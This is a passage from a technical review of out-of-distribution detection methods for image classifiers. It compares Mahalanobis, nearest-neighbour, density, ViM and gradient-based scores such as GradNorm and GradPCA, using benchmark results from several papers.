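The distance is sensitive to errors in the inverse covariance. In the example, if a poor estimate puts the second variance at 0.05 instead of 0.25, an ordinary ID image one standard deviation from the mean in that direction gets a squared distance of 5 instead of 1. Constant or redundant features make Σ impossible to invert. *Igeood* (2022) notes that the matrix often lacks full rank, in which case a pseudo-inverse replaces the inverse. The pseudo-inverse ignores directions in which the training features never vary, although an OOD image might well vary there.

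### Removing the length of the feature vector

A good estimate of Σ does not help if the Gaussian model itself is wrong. Müller and Hein (2025) tested this assumption in *Mahalanobis++* by measuring the lengths of feature vectors. Samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie in a thin shell, so the feature vectors of a class should all have nearly the same length. In SwinV2-B, a transformer with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, the lengths varied far more than the Gaussian model predicts, both within classes and between them.

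Variation in the length of feature vectors distorted the score, because long vectors got large distances and short ones got small distances whether or not the image was in-distribution. A plain black image produces little activity in the network and therefore a short vector, so the detector may accept it as in-distribution. The Mahalanobis score failed on 10 of 17 kinds of synthetic noise and other simple images with SwinV2, and on 14 with a vision transformer pretrained with CLIP, which matches images to captions.

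Their remedy, which benchmarks list as MDS++, divides every feature vector by its length before computing anything else:

ẑ = z / ‖z‖.

The detector then estimates the means and covariance from the normalised training features and applies the original formula. It needs no extra data and has no constants to tune. It passed all 17 simple tests on both networks. On NINCO, a set of OOD photographs free of ImageNet objects, the FPR95 of SwinV2-B fell from 58.2% to 31.3%.

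Müller and Hein repeated the comparison on 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD datasets. Normalisation lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%, compared with 48.9% for nearest-neighbour distance and 52.7% for maximum softmax probability. It helped on 41 of the 44 networks, most of all on a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, where FPR95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers trained with the augreg recipe, and their feature lengths already behaved roughly as a Gaussian predicts. This is good support for the explanation, which implies that normalisation should help such networks little.

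### Nearest neighbours and hubs

The k-nearest-neighbour score (KNN) makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. It keeps the normalised features of the training images and uses the distance to the k-th closest one:

S(x) = −‖ẑ − ẑ₍ₖ₎‖.

A larger k protects against stray training images. If one mislabelled or unusual training image lies beside an OOD image, a detector with k = 1 accepts the OOD image, while one with k = 50 still requires 49 other neighbours nearby. KNN doesn't need labels, but it needs the feature bank. With all 1.28 million ImageNet training images and 768 features per image, the bank holds nearly a billion numbers, about 700 times as many as the Mahalanobis detector stores, and KNN has to search it for every test image.

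The characteristic failure of nearest-neighbour scores is hubness, where a few stored points become near neighbours of too many others. In a 768-dimensional Gaussian with unit variances, a typical sample lies about 28 units from the mean, and two typical samples lie about 39 units apart. A stored feature near the mean is therefore closer to almost every sample than the samples are to each other, and it can be close to an OOD feature too. Normalising the features removes differences in length, but hubs can still form around a common direction.

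Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, report that KNN had an average AUROC of 44.8 and an average FPR95 of 97.7% on one ImageNet vision transformer, which they attribute to hubness. Results this poor can't be a general property of transformers, because Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, measured average FPR95s between 34% and 54% for KNN on four vision transformers. The two groups used different OOD datasets. Their feature banks may also have differed in size, since Yang and colleagues used only about 13 training images per class to fit their own method on ImageNet.

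### Principal-component residuals and ViM

Another way to use the training features is to find the directions in which they vary most and measure what is left of a new feature vector outside them. If the columns of P are the main directions, the residual is

r(x) = ‖z − PPᵀz‖,

with z measured from a fixed origin. In the two-dimensional example, the main direction is the horizontal axis. The residual is 0 for the point (3, 0) and 1.5 for (0, 1.5), so the residual agrees with the Mahalanobis distance about which one is more suspicious.

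The two scores give different results for a point at (20, 0). The point is far from both classes, with a squared Mahalanobis distance of 36 from B, but its residual is 0 because it lies on the horizontal axis. The residual cannot detect an unusual feature vector that lies within the main directions. It also depends on the number of directions chosen for P.

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, adds information from the classifier's output. It treats the residual as the logit of an imaginary extra class, αr(x), where α makes the average virtual logit on training data equal to the average top logit. The softmax probability of the extra class is then the OOD score. This gives the same ranking as

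ViM(x) = log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)) − α r(x),

which is the negative energy minus a scaled residual. If the average residual is 0.4 and the average top logit is 8, α is 20, and the point (0, 1.5) gets a virtual logit of 30, enough to outweigh any ordinary logit. Neither part of ViM needs class labels, although the logits come from a trained classifier. The combination helps when only one part fails. At (20, 0), both parts can fail, because the residual is zero and the logits may be large. Yang and colleagues also point out that the residual has only a size, so the detector cannot tell whether it points in a direction typical of the predicted class.

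### Densities on pixels and densities on features

The Mahalanobis score is a kind of likelihood score. With a shared covariance, the log-density of the closest class is a constant minus half the squared distance, so the log-density and the Mahalanobis score rank images identically. The likelihood and feature families therefore differ mainly in whether the density describes pixels or features.

*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* explains why pixels are a poor choice for flows. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson examined coupling layers, the building blocks of Glow and of an older flow called RealNVP. Each layer splits the pixels into two parts, x_a and x_b, leaves x_a alone and changes x_b to

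(x_b + t(x_a)) · exp(s(x_a)),

where a neural network computes t and s. The layer adds the sum of the values in s to the log-likelihood, so large values are good. But they also magnify whatever remains in the brackets, and the flow's Gaussian noise distribution penalises large outputs. The layer can afford a large s only if −t(x_a) predicts x_b accurately. If the prediction error for a pixel is about 0.1, the layer can magnify it tenfold and gain 2.3 in log-likelihood. If the error is 0.01, the layer can magnify it a hundredfold and gain 4.6.

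An image gets a high likelihood whenever one part of it predicts the other. With the usual checkerboard split, a pixel's neighbours predict it well in almost any image, especially a smooth one. A flow trained only on pictures of clothing predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits just as easily.

Kirichenko and colleagues then split images into top and bottom halves, so that the layers could no longer predict pixels from their neighbours. The first layer predicted the bottom half badly, as one would expect. The next layers predicted their halves almost perfectly, even for digits, because the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, which later layers then used. Narrowing the network that computes s and t makes this harder, and it improved detection.

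"Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data" also reports that OOD detection improved when flows were trained on high-level features extracted from the images instead of on pixels. A feature vector has no neighbouring pixels, so the flow can't use the shortcut of copying from them. However, the feature extractor also brings knowledge from its own training, which the pixel flow never had, and some of the gain must come from that knowledge.

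Even with better features, density is not an ideal score. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, fitted the model behind the Mahalanobis score, one Gaussian per class, to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50. They then worsened the fit by blending the covariance matrix towards the identity, at which point the Mahalanobis distance becomes the Euclidean distance. The likelihood of held-out ID data fell, but the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from new classes, rose steadily. Lee and colleagues had found the opposite on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, where the Mahalanobis distance beat the Euclidean distance against Tiny ImageNet. Whether the covariance helps therefore depends on the features and the data.

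Li and colleagues also tested a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet, which models an autoencoder's compressed codes of images instead of pixels. Its diffusion loss detected iNaturalist photographs reasonably well but failed badly on textures, which the model often reconstructed accurately though it was not trained on them. This suggests that an autoencoder's codes can't replace features that describe what an image shows.

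In language models, the corresponding choice is between perplexity and distances between embeddings. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token,

PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) ),

so it is a likelihood score corrected for length. By the same reasoning as for smooth images, formulaic text should get a low perplexity even on an unfamiliar subject. An embedding is the feature vector of a text, and a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour score can use it directly. Embeddings of the input also have a practical advantage in tasks such as summarisation. A detector can reject an unfamiliar article before the model writes anything, whereas the perplexity of a summary exists only once there is a summary.

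In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) developed a lightweight detector for summarisation and translation models. They expect unfamiliar inputs to reduce these models' performance even more than that of classifiers, because the models make a long chain of predictions. The detector also supports selective generation, in which the system returns outputs that are likely to be good and otherwise abstains.

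Output scores can have the same problem in a language classifier. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, on sentence pairs from two other datasets. Its accuracy on familiar data was 96.3%, yet four output scores had FPR95s of 95% to 96% on one dataset and 83% to 88% on the other. They did not test perplexity or embedding distances on this model, so the result shows only that high accuracy does not guarantee detection.

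### How pretraining and fine-tuning change the result

Janiak and colleagues kept the detectors fixed and varied the network. They took publicly available vision transformers from several families, fitted the class means and covariance on ImageNet-1K training images, and tested on the same five OOD datasets as Müller and Hein. They included the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance under one Gaussian fitted to all classes together:

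RMD(x) = min_c [ (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) − (z − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀) ].

This is a likelihood ratio computed on features. The subtraction should cancel whatever makes an image unusual for reasons unrelated to its class, as with the background models for pixels.

The table gives average FPR95 in percent (lower is better) for base-size networks. ImageNet-1K is drawn from the much larger ImageNet-21K. Masked pretraining uses unlabeled images to teach a network to fill in hidden parts of them.

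| Network | Training | Mahalanobis | Relative | MDS++ | KNN | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | ImageNet-1K | 45.7 | 45.0 | 45.4 | 50.0 | 53.0 |
| ViT | ImageNet-21K | 53.2 | 39.8 | – | – | – |
| ViT | ImageNet-21K, then 1K | 35.7 | 37.6 | 38.7 | 47.7 | 36.1 |
| EVA-02 | Masked, then ImageNet-1K | 37.6 | 40.3 | 37.4 | 40.6 | 43.9 |
| EVA-02 | Masked, then ImageNet-21K | 56.5 | 36.7 | 50.6 | 55.0 | 32.9 |
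| EVA-02 | Masked, then ImageNet-21K, then 1K | 40.8 | 40.3 | 38.2 | 42.3 | 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | Unlabelled images only | 33.8 | 41.4 | 34.5 | 40.2 | 28.9 |

The three ViTs have the same architecture and image size, yet the Mahalanobis FPR95 ranges from 35.7% to 53.2%. This 17.5-point range is more than twice the average gain from normalisation in Müller and Hein's experiments. The ranking of the five detectors also changes, with ViM the worst on the ViT trained only on ImageNet-1K and the best by a wide margin on DINOv2. A feature score's result on a ViT is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the ViT was trained.

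The relative distance helps most on networks that have not been fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. A plausible reason is that a network trained on about 21,000 classes keeps many distinctions that are irrelevant to the thousand ID classes. The plain distance counts variation along all of them, while the relative distance subtracts much of it. On DINOv2, however, the relative distance was almost 8 points worse.

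Classification accuracy predicted detection performance poorly. Even networks that differed in accuracy by more than 10 points did not reliably differ in FPR95.

Janiak and colleagues looked for a better predictor in the geometry of the ID features. Their first quantity is the local intrinsic dimension m, which they estimate from the distances r₁, …, r_k to an image's k = 50 nearest neighbours:

m = −[ (1/k) Σⱼ log(rⱼ / r_k) ]⁻¹,

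averaged over images. If most neighbours are almost as far away as the last one, m is large, because volume in many dimensions is concentrated near the edge. The second quantity, s, is the slope of a straight line through the logarithms of the eigenvalues of Σ, in order of size. A steep slope means that the images of a class differ mainly in a few directions. Across networks, a lower product m·|s| went with better detection, for all the Mahalanobis variants they tried.

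They then changed the geometry without touching the network, by rescaling each feature vector to

z / ‖z‖^β.

Setting β = 0 gives the plain Mahalanobis distance and β = 1 gives MDS++. The best β varied widely between networks and OOD datasets, so β was chosen for each network from the curve of m·|s| against β, using only ID data. Over 21 networks, the chosen β gave an average FPR95 of 37.2%, compared with 37.6% for MDS++ and 40.4% for the plain distance. The normalisation in MDS++ therefore accounted for 2.8 of the 3.2 percentage points gained over the plain distance.

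The selection rule also weakens the geometric explanation. Networks with lower m·|s| detected better, but within one network the rule usually picks the β at which m·|s| is highest. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship across networks need not match the one within a network. The product may be a useful statistic without being the reason some networks detect better.

For any β other than 1, the rescaling can be undone exactly, so the features before and after it contain the same information. By the principle of Le Lan and Dinh, an ideal detector should give the same answers for both sets of features. The Mahalanobis score satisfies this for linear maps, because the covariance changes along with the features, but not for this non-linear rescaling. Using features instead of pixels reduces the dependence on coordinates but does not remove it.

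Both large comparisons found that normalisation made results about 3 points worse on base-size and large augreg transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. But Müller and Hein found MDS++ 7 points better than ViM on average, while Janiak and colleagues found them practically equal, at 37.6% and 37.7%. Much of this difference probably comes from the choice of networks, because Müller and Hein included convolutional networks, and ViM did much worse than MDS++ on many of them. The choice of datasets also matters. In the experiments of Janiak and colleagues, MDS++ did better than ViM on NINCO alone, at 45.0% against 51.5%.

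### Features that were never learned

Li and colleagues think using feature scores for OOD detection is misconceived. A feature score measures whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, but the user wants to know whether the input comes from a different distribution. Training a classifier doesn't require it to learn features that separate its own classes from classes it has never seen. They trained a ResNet-18 to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached about 95% accuracy. Fur and four legs are enough to tell a cat from a truck, so the network could do this without learning how cats differ from dogs. When they used dogs as OOD data, the dog features largely overlapped with the cat features, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537.

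To measure the problem on ImageNet, they trained a linear classifier, the oracle, to separate ID features from the features of a particular OOD dataset, information that no real detector has. They then tested it on unseen images from the same two sources. They call the gap between the oracle's AUROC and a perfect score the irreducible error. On ImageNet-OOD, this error fell only slowly as networks grew and was still above 5% for the largest DINOv2 model.

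The linear oracle's shortfall is not necessarily irreducible, because a feature score can outperform the oracle. If the ID features form a ball and the OOD features surround it, no linear boundary separates them, but the Mahalanobis distance does so perfectly. A large shortfall still suggests that the two groups are hard to separate.

The second part of their argument is stronger. Even when the features contain the relevant information, the detector cannot identify which directions in feature space carry it. Li and colleagues projected features onto their leading principal components, computed from ID and OOD images together. They tried four numbers of components and kept the one with the best AUROC. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by an average of more than 10 points across two ResNets and two vision transformers. But the best components were specific to each dataset. Those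 chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection there and worsened it on textures and iNaturalist. Lee and Kang's fitted linear maps had the same weakness.

Combining features with logits does not reliably solve this. Li and colleagues tried ViM and a simple sum of the Mahalanobis and softmax scores, and neither consistently beat both of the simpler scores it was compared with. They acknowledge that larger and more varied pretraining helped more, because a network that has learned many distinctions is more likely to have learned the relevant one. However, some of that gain is suspect because ImageNet-OOD consists of images from ImageNet-21K, and a network pretrained on that dataset may already have seen the supposedly new classes.

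The best reply to the objection is that classifiers learn more than they need. Yang and colleagues split each feature vector into a part along the weight vector w of the predicted class and a part at right angles to it:

z∥ = (zᵀw / ‖w‖²) w, z⊥ = z − z∥.

The logit of the predicted class depends only on z∥, apart from any constant bias. But z⊥ also carried useful information, because the z⊥ vectors of familiar images in the same class tended to point in a common direction, while those of OOD images did not. The CORE detector measures the cosine between z⊥ and the average direction for the predicted class, standardises it, and adds the standardised negative energy. Over five combinations of network and ID dataset, CORE had an average AUROC of 84.9, compared with 83.6 for MDS++ and 80.6 for energy alone.

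This shows that useful information can remain outside the direction that determines the winning logit. The logits of the other classes can still depend on z⊥, so it does not support Yang and colleagues' claim that the classifier discards this information. The two halves of their score had a correlation of 0.30 to 0.40, although they describe the halves as failing approximately independently. The reply also does not help with the cats and dogs, because z⊥ will not contain a difference that the network never learned.

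I think the objection is right that classifiers can't guarantee detection, but it understates how useful they can be. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath had already proved that every single-input score has a blind spot, whichever model it comes from. The cats-and-dogs example shows where that blind spot lies for a narrowly trained classifier, while the ImageNet results show that a broadly trained one can still be useful on many datasets.

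Li and colleagues did not test gradient scores, but the effect of their objection on the last layer follows from the chain rule. The logits are f = Wz + b, so for any loss L computed from them,

∂L/∂W = (∂L/∂f) zᵀ.

Both factors of the last-layer gradient depend on the image only through its penultimate features z. If images of a dog and a cat have the same features, they have the same gradient, and no score based on that gradient can separate them. The objection therefore applies fully to GradNorm, which uses only this layer.

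Gradients of earlier layers can still differ between the dog and the cat even if later layers erase the difference. In a fully connected layer with input h, the gradient is the product of an error signal and hᵀ, so it can reflect a difference in h. But a feature score can also use h directly, as the layer-by-layer version of the Mahalanobis detector did in 2018. If a gradient score over the whole network beats a feature score from the penultimate layer, the reason may be that it uses more layers, so a fair comparison has to give both scores access to the same ones.

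## The inventors' experiments: gradient against feature scores in classifiers

The best-known claim that gradient scores beat feature scores concerns classifiers. Huang and colleagues introduced GradNorm in 2021 and announced "the superiority of GradNorm over both output-based and feature-based methods". GradNorm uses only the last-layer gradient, so its success can't come from information that the penultimate features lack, though it could come from using the information in those features better.

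### GradNorm and its uniform target

A gradient needs a loss, and a loss normally needs a label, which a detector doesn't have. GradNorm replaces the label with a uniform distribution over the C classes. With p_c for the softmax probability of class c, the loss is the divergence

D = −(1/C) Σ_c log p_c − log C,

which is zero if all classes are equally likely and grows as the prediction becomes more confident. The detector then works in four steps:

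1. Run the image through the network and record its penultimate feature vector z and its softmax probabilities.
2. Differentiate D with respect to each logit, which gives an error of p_c − 1/C.
3. Multiply every error by every entry of z to get the gradient for each weight in the last layer.
4. Add up the absolute values of all these products (the L1 norm).

The score is therefore

S(x) = Σᵢ Σ_c | zᵢ (p_c − 1/C) |,

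and a high value suggests ID data. The method needs no training images, and it doesn't have to backpropagate through the rest of the network.

For example, a classifier with three classes might assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 to an image with features (2, 1). The errors are 0.567, −0.283 and −0.283. Their absolute values sum to 1.133, and multiplying by 3, the sum of the feature values, gives a score of 3.4. A second image has features (1, 2) and less certain probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The absolute values of its errors sum to 0.333 and its features also sum to 3, so its score is 1.0.

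The order reverses if the loss is the ordinary cross-entropy for the predicted class. The first image's errors become −0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, giving a gradient norm of 0.6, and the second image's norm is 3.0. Training minimises this loss on familiar images, so their gradients are small. With the uniform target, the gradient instead measures how far the prediction is from total uncertainty, and predictions for familiar images are usually far from it.

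Huang and colleagues tested both targets and found that the norms for the predicted label overlapped heavily between ID and OOD images. On SUN, a collection of scene photographs, the predicted-label version had an FPR95 of 94.83%, compared with 46.48% for GradNorm and 95% for a random score. This may be because the norm is the product of feature size and output error. If familiar images have larger features and smaller errors, the two effects partly cancel when the target is the predicted label but reinforce each other when it is uniform.

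### The comparison behind the claim

The main experiment used ImageNet-1K as ID data and iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures as OOD data. SUN and Places both contain scenes. Huang and colleagues also ran a smaller network on CIFAR. The table gives average FPR95 and AUROC in percent.

| Network | ID data | GradNorm | Mahalanobis | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetv2-101 | ImageNet-1K | 54.70 / 86.31 | 81.69 / 62.02 | 71.03 / 82.74 |
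| DenseNet-121 | ImageNet-1K | 41.00 / 88.07 | 88.93 / 46.80 | 51.29 / 87.30 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 28.39 / 93.12 | 37.16 / 86.84 | 39.70 / 92.59 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-100 | 56.10 / 81.72 | 72.41 / 77.57 | 70.57 / 78.01 |

GradNorm had the best averages on all four rows. Its lead over energy, the strongest output score on ImageNet, was large in FPR95 but only 0.77 points in AUROC on DenseNet-121. But the comparison included only one feature score, Mahalanobis, whose AUROC on DenseNet-121 was below chance, and all three networks were convolutional.

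Mahalanobis still did better than GradNorm on some datasets. On Textures, its FPR95 was lower in the tests with ResNetv2-101 (52.23% compared with 61.42%), CIFAR-10 (28.83% compared with 37.71%) and CIFAR-100 (42.71% compared with 57.75%). GradNorm's average advantage on CIFAR-10 came mostly from scene datasets such as Places, where Mahalanobis had an FPR95 of 89.24%.

Huang and colleagues suggest that Mahalanobis failed on ImageNet because the Gaussian estimate is less workable with a thousand classes. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, since the plain Mahalanobis distance did far better on average across the 44 ImageNet networks that Müller and Hein tested, though on different OOD datasets. Tuning may also have contributed, because Huang and colleagues fitted the layer weights using ID images and adversarial examples (images altered slightly to fool the network). Adversarial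 examples may be a poor substitute for photographs of new classes.

GradNorm's performance also depends on the choice of norm and the width of the network. With the L2 norm instead of L1, its average FPR95 on ResNetv2-101 rose from 54.70% to 76.83%, worse than energy. The best norm varied between datasets. On Textures, an exponent of 0.8 gave 33.40%, compared with 61.42% for L1. In a separate comparison of five networks from the same family, FPR95 rose from 55.84% to 66.20% when the 101-layer network was made three times as wide. Huang and colleagues conclude that GradNorm suits networks of moderate size, which limits its use for detecting OOD inputs to large modern models.

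### The last layer and the layers before it

Huang and colleagues computed the gradient norm for different parts of ResNetv2-101, and it detected out-of-distribution inputs best when they used the last layer alone. If gradients contain useful information beyond the penultimate features, adding the earlier layers should have helped.

| Parameters used | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
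| Last layer | 54.70 | 86.31 |
| All parameters | 69.35 | 81.14 |
| Block 4 | 65.07 | 85.11 |
| Block 3 | 71.73 | 78.11 |
| Block 2 | 74.34 | 76.63 |
| Block 1 (nearest the image) | 73.52 | 76.41 |

The earlier gradients may still be useful despite this result. A few layers with large gradients can dominate a single norm over all parameters, which is why Dauncey and colleagues standardised each layer separately in generative models.

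Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022), in *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, similarly keep a classifier's layers separate. They give every image a "confounding label" that marks all classes as correct at once, and compute the squared gradient norm for each set of parameters in the network. A small neural network is then trained on these norms to distinguish ID from OOD images. They expect an unfamiliar image to require larger changes to the model.

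The gradient detector's results against Mahalanobis were mixed. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it had an AUROC of 99.84 against SVHN, compared with 97.10 for Mahalanobis. Both scored 99.86 on the scene dataset LSUN. On Tiny ImageNet, the OOD set that most resembles CIFAR-10, the gradient detector scored 96.92 and Mahalanobis 99.68, and the gap was similar on a DenseNet. With SVHN as ID data, the gradient detector scored higher in five of six comparisons, and the two were practically tied in the sixth.

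These near-perfect figures overstate what the gradients can do, because the small network was trained on images from the same OOD dataset it was tested on. Like the linear maps that Lee and Kang fitted, it may have learned to recognise those particular datasets. Huang and colleagues tested an earlier detector from the same group on ImageNet, using random noise instead of real OOD images for training. Its average AUROC was 78.27, below that of the energy score. But its FPR95 on Textures was 18 points lower than GradNorm's, so the layer-wise norms contained a signal that GradNorm misses.

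### Keeping the direction of the gradient

A gradient's norm measures its size but not its direction. Three later methods also use the direction, and they differ in which layer they use and how they combine direction with size.

Behpour, Doan and colleagues (2023), in *GradOrth*, start from the last-layer gradient, which is the product ω zᵀ of an output error ω and the feature vector z. They collect penultimate features from a few training images per class (ten on ImageNet) and compute the main directions of those features by singular value decomposition. If the columns of S are these directions, the score is the length of the projected gradient,

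‖ω zᵀ S Sᵀ‖ = ‖ω‖ · ‖S Sᵀ z‖.

The equality follows from the rule for the norm of an outer product. GradOrth therefore multiplies the size of the output error by the length of the feature vector inside the main ID directions. The closely related principal-component residual measures the length outside them. GradOrth's length excludes any part of the feature vector outside the main ID directions, but GradOrth can still classify a vector as ID if it is extremely long within them.

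Wu's method uses the whole network. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection*, differentiate the energy score with respect to every parameter, which needs no label:

∇E = −Σ_c p_c ∇f_c.

For a ResNet-50, this gives a vector of about 25.6 million numbers per image. They centre and rescale each coordinate using training data, then project the vector onto a much smaller space. On ImageNet, they use the average gradient of each class as one direction, which leaves 1,000 numbers per image. On CIFAR-10, they mostly use 200 principal components. Any existing detector can then use the reduced gradient in place of a feature vector.

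The reduction saves memory and also widens the gap between ID and OOD gradients. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, projecting onto the 200 components shortened an unseen ID gradient by 8% and an SVHN gradient by 87%. In the full space, the average distance to the nearest training gradient was 1.32 for ID images and 1.87 for OOD images. After the projection, these distances were 0.49 and 1.84.

Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, also begin with average gradients for each class, but by default they use only the parameters of the last hidden layer, just before the classifier's final linear layer. They differentiate the average of the logits. After subtracting the overall mean gradient ḡ, they find the principal components of the class averages and score an image by

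s(x) = ‖P(g(x) − ḡ)‖ / ‖g(x) − ḡ‖,

where P projects onto those components. The score is the share of the gradient's length that lies in familiar directions, so it runs from 0 to 1 and ignores the gradient's size entirely. A gradient of (3, 4) with only the first direction familiar scores 3/5 = 0.6, and so does (30, 40).

The theoretical support comes from the neural tangent kernel, a matrix of inner products between the gradients for pairs of images. In well-trained classifiers, images of the same class tend to have similar gradients, while gradients of different classes are nearly unrelated. ID gradients therefore concentrate near a subspace with about one dimension per class. Seleznova and colleagues prove that if ID vectors lie in such a subspace, an input whose vector points partly outside it cannot be ID, provided the map from images to vectors is continuous there.

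They extend this to an imperfectly estimated subspace. Let ε bound the error in the estimated covariance matrix, and let λ be the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the true one. An input is then guaranteed to be OOD if

s(x)² < 1 − 2ε / (λ − ε).

If λ is 1 and ε is 0.1, any input with a squared score below 0.778 is OOD. The guarantee no longer applies if ID vectors fill the whole space, because no vector can then lie outside it.

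However, the theorem applies to any vector computed from an image, including the penultimate features, so it explains when a projection works but doesn't show that gradients work better. Seleznova and colleagues argue separately that gradients have an advantage because an OOD image is less likely to land in the familiar subspace when the full space has so many more dimensions. They also note that penultimate features often concentrate in a similarly small subspace. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the extra dimensions help.

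### The same scores on features and gradients

Wu and colleagues came closest to a controlled test by running the same detectors on penultimate features and on reduced gradients from the same ImageNet networks. KNN, the nearest-neighbour distance, is the only feature score they ran on all four networks. They also included ReAct, which caps unusually large feature values and then computes the energy. The table shows average FPR95 over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures.

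| Network | KNN, features | KNN, gradients | Energy, features | Energy, gradients | ReAct, features | ReAct, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.30 | 43.43 | 57.47 | 27.90 | 30.70 | 23.03 |
| MobileNetV2 | 86.50 | 65.32 | 58.87 | 55.05 | 50.11 | 45.53 |
| DenseNet-121 | 88.86 | 70.00 | 50.41 | 50.56 | 43.47 | 40.66 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 60.43 | 56.25 | 29.17 | 26.88 | 33.29 | 23.75 |

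Gradient scores did better than feature scores in 11 of the 12 comparisons. This is the best evidence for gradients in any of these papers, because each comparison uses the same network for both scores and the advantage appears on convolutional networks and a transformer.

In the energy and ReAct columns, though, the gradient and feature versions differ in more than their input. A reduced gradient has no logits, so Wu and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on the gradients of 50,000 labelled training images, whereas the ordinary feature versions used the network's existing last layer. Some of the improvement may come from the new classifier.

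KNN avoids this problem because it needs no new classifier. Using gradients instead of features improved its AUROC greatly on MobileNetV2 and DenseNet-121, but the feature version did only about as well as guessing on these networks, with AUROCs of 51.01 and 47.07. On the transformer, where the feature version worked reasonably well, gradients raised the AUROC only from 84.11 to 84.54.

The ResNet-50 result depends heavily on one dataset. On Places, three of the detectors that used gradients had an FPR95 of 0.00% and an AUROC of 100.00, and a fourth came within 0.01 points. Places and SUN both contain ordinary scenes, yet ReAct on gradients accepted 45.34% of the SUN images as in-distribution. It also accepted between 37% and 57% of the Places images on the other three networks. Wu and colleagues take the perfect result as a sign of a large difference in gradient space. I suspect a difference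 in how the images were prepared, but their experiments don't show which explanation is right. Without Places, ReAct's average FPR95 is 29.8% on features and 30.7% on gradients, so the advantage of using gradients disappears for ReAct, and for KNN it shrinks from 12.9 points to 2.8.

Mahalanobis did worse on gradients than on features. On ResNet-50, its average FPR95 rose from 81.51% to 87.30% and its AUROC fell from 64.09 to 49.31. Wu and colleagues left it out of the other ImageNet comparisons because it was so weak on ResNet-50. The omission is unfortunate for the transformer comparison, where Mahalanobis could have been the strongest feature score. On a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, Janiak and colleagues found that its FPR95 was 12 points lower than KNN's.

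On CIFAR-10, KNN on gradients beat the best distance score on features by less than one point of FPR95 on three of four networks. On ResNet-18, it reached 21.55%, compared with 22.27% for Mahalanobis. The gap was much larger on the fourth network, MobileNetV2, where KNN had an FPR95 of 36.83% on gradients and 56.42% on features. Near-OOD results on ResNet-18 were also close, with an AUROC of 91.54 for gradients and 90.45 for features against CIFAR-100, and 90.92 and 90.66 against Tiny ImageNet.

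Wu and colleagues highlight an 11.15-point reduction in FPR95 on ImageNet, from 30.70% to 19.55%, achieved by adding the feature and gradient versions of ReAct together. This shows that the two versions can complement each other, but not that one can replace the other. The method is also slow. Scoring one image with ResNet-50 took about 0.75 seconds, nearly all of it spent computing the gradient, whereas GradPCA processed more than 100 ImageNet images per second on its inventors' hardware.

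### How pretraining changes the baseline

Seleznova and colleagues compared networks trained only on the ID dataset with networks pretrained on the much larger ImageNet-21K. The table gives average AUROCs. DICE, an output score, computes the energy after removing the less important last-layer weights.

| Network | ID data | Pretrained on ImageNet-21K | GradPCA | Mahalanobis | KNN | DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
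| ResNetV2-50 | CIFAR-100 | Yes | 94.01 | 90.71 | 92.19 | 93.20 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | No | 86.04 | 83.72 | 83.89 | 82.80 |
| ResNetV2-101 | ImageNet-1K | Yes | 82.10 | 74.72 | 72.97 | 70.58 |
| ResNetV2-50 | ImageNet-1K | No | 90.22 | 43.59 | 61.31 | 91.72 |

GradPCA beat both distance scores, KNN and Mahalanobis, on every network, and it never did badly. On CIFAR-100 it led KNN by about two points. Its largest lead was on the ImageNet network without extra pretraining, where Mahalanobis fell below chance. DICE beat GradPCA on that network.

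On the pretrained ImageNet network, GradPCA had a worse average FPR95 than Mahalanobis (66.22% against 61.97%), even though its AUROC was more than seven points higher. The results varied by dataset. Mahalanobis accepted 31.00% of the Textures images and GradPCA accepted 60.74%, but GradPCA had a much higher AUROC on both scene datasets.

These results help explain the original GradNorm comparison. Huang and colleagues used a ResNetv2-101 from Big Transfer, the same collection of Google models, in the version trained only on ImageNet-1K. Mahalanobis also failed when Seleznova and colleagues used a different implementation of it on a smaller network trained the same way. Its failure is therefore probably due more to these networks' features than to the tuning. The pretrained network was also deeper, so pretraining may not account for the whole difference.

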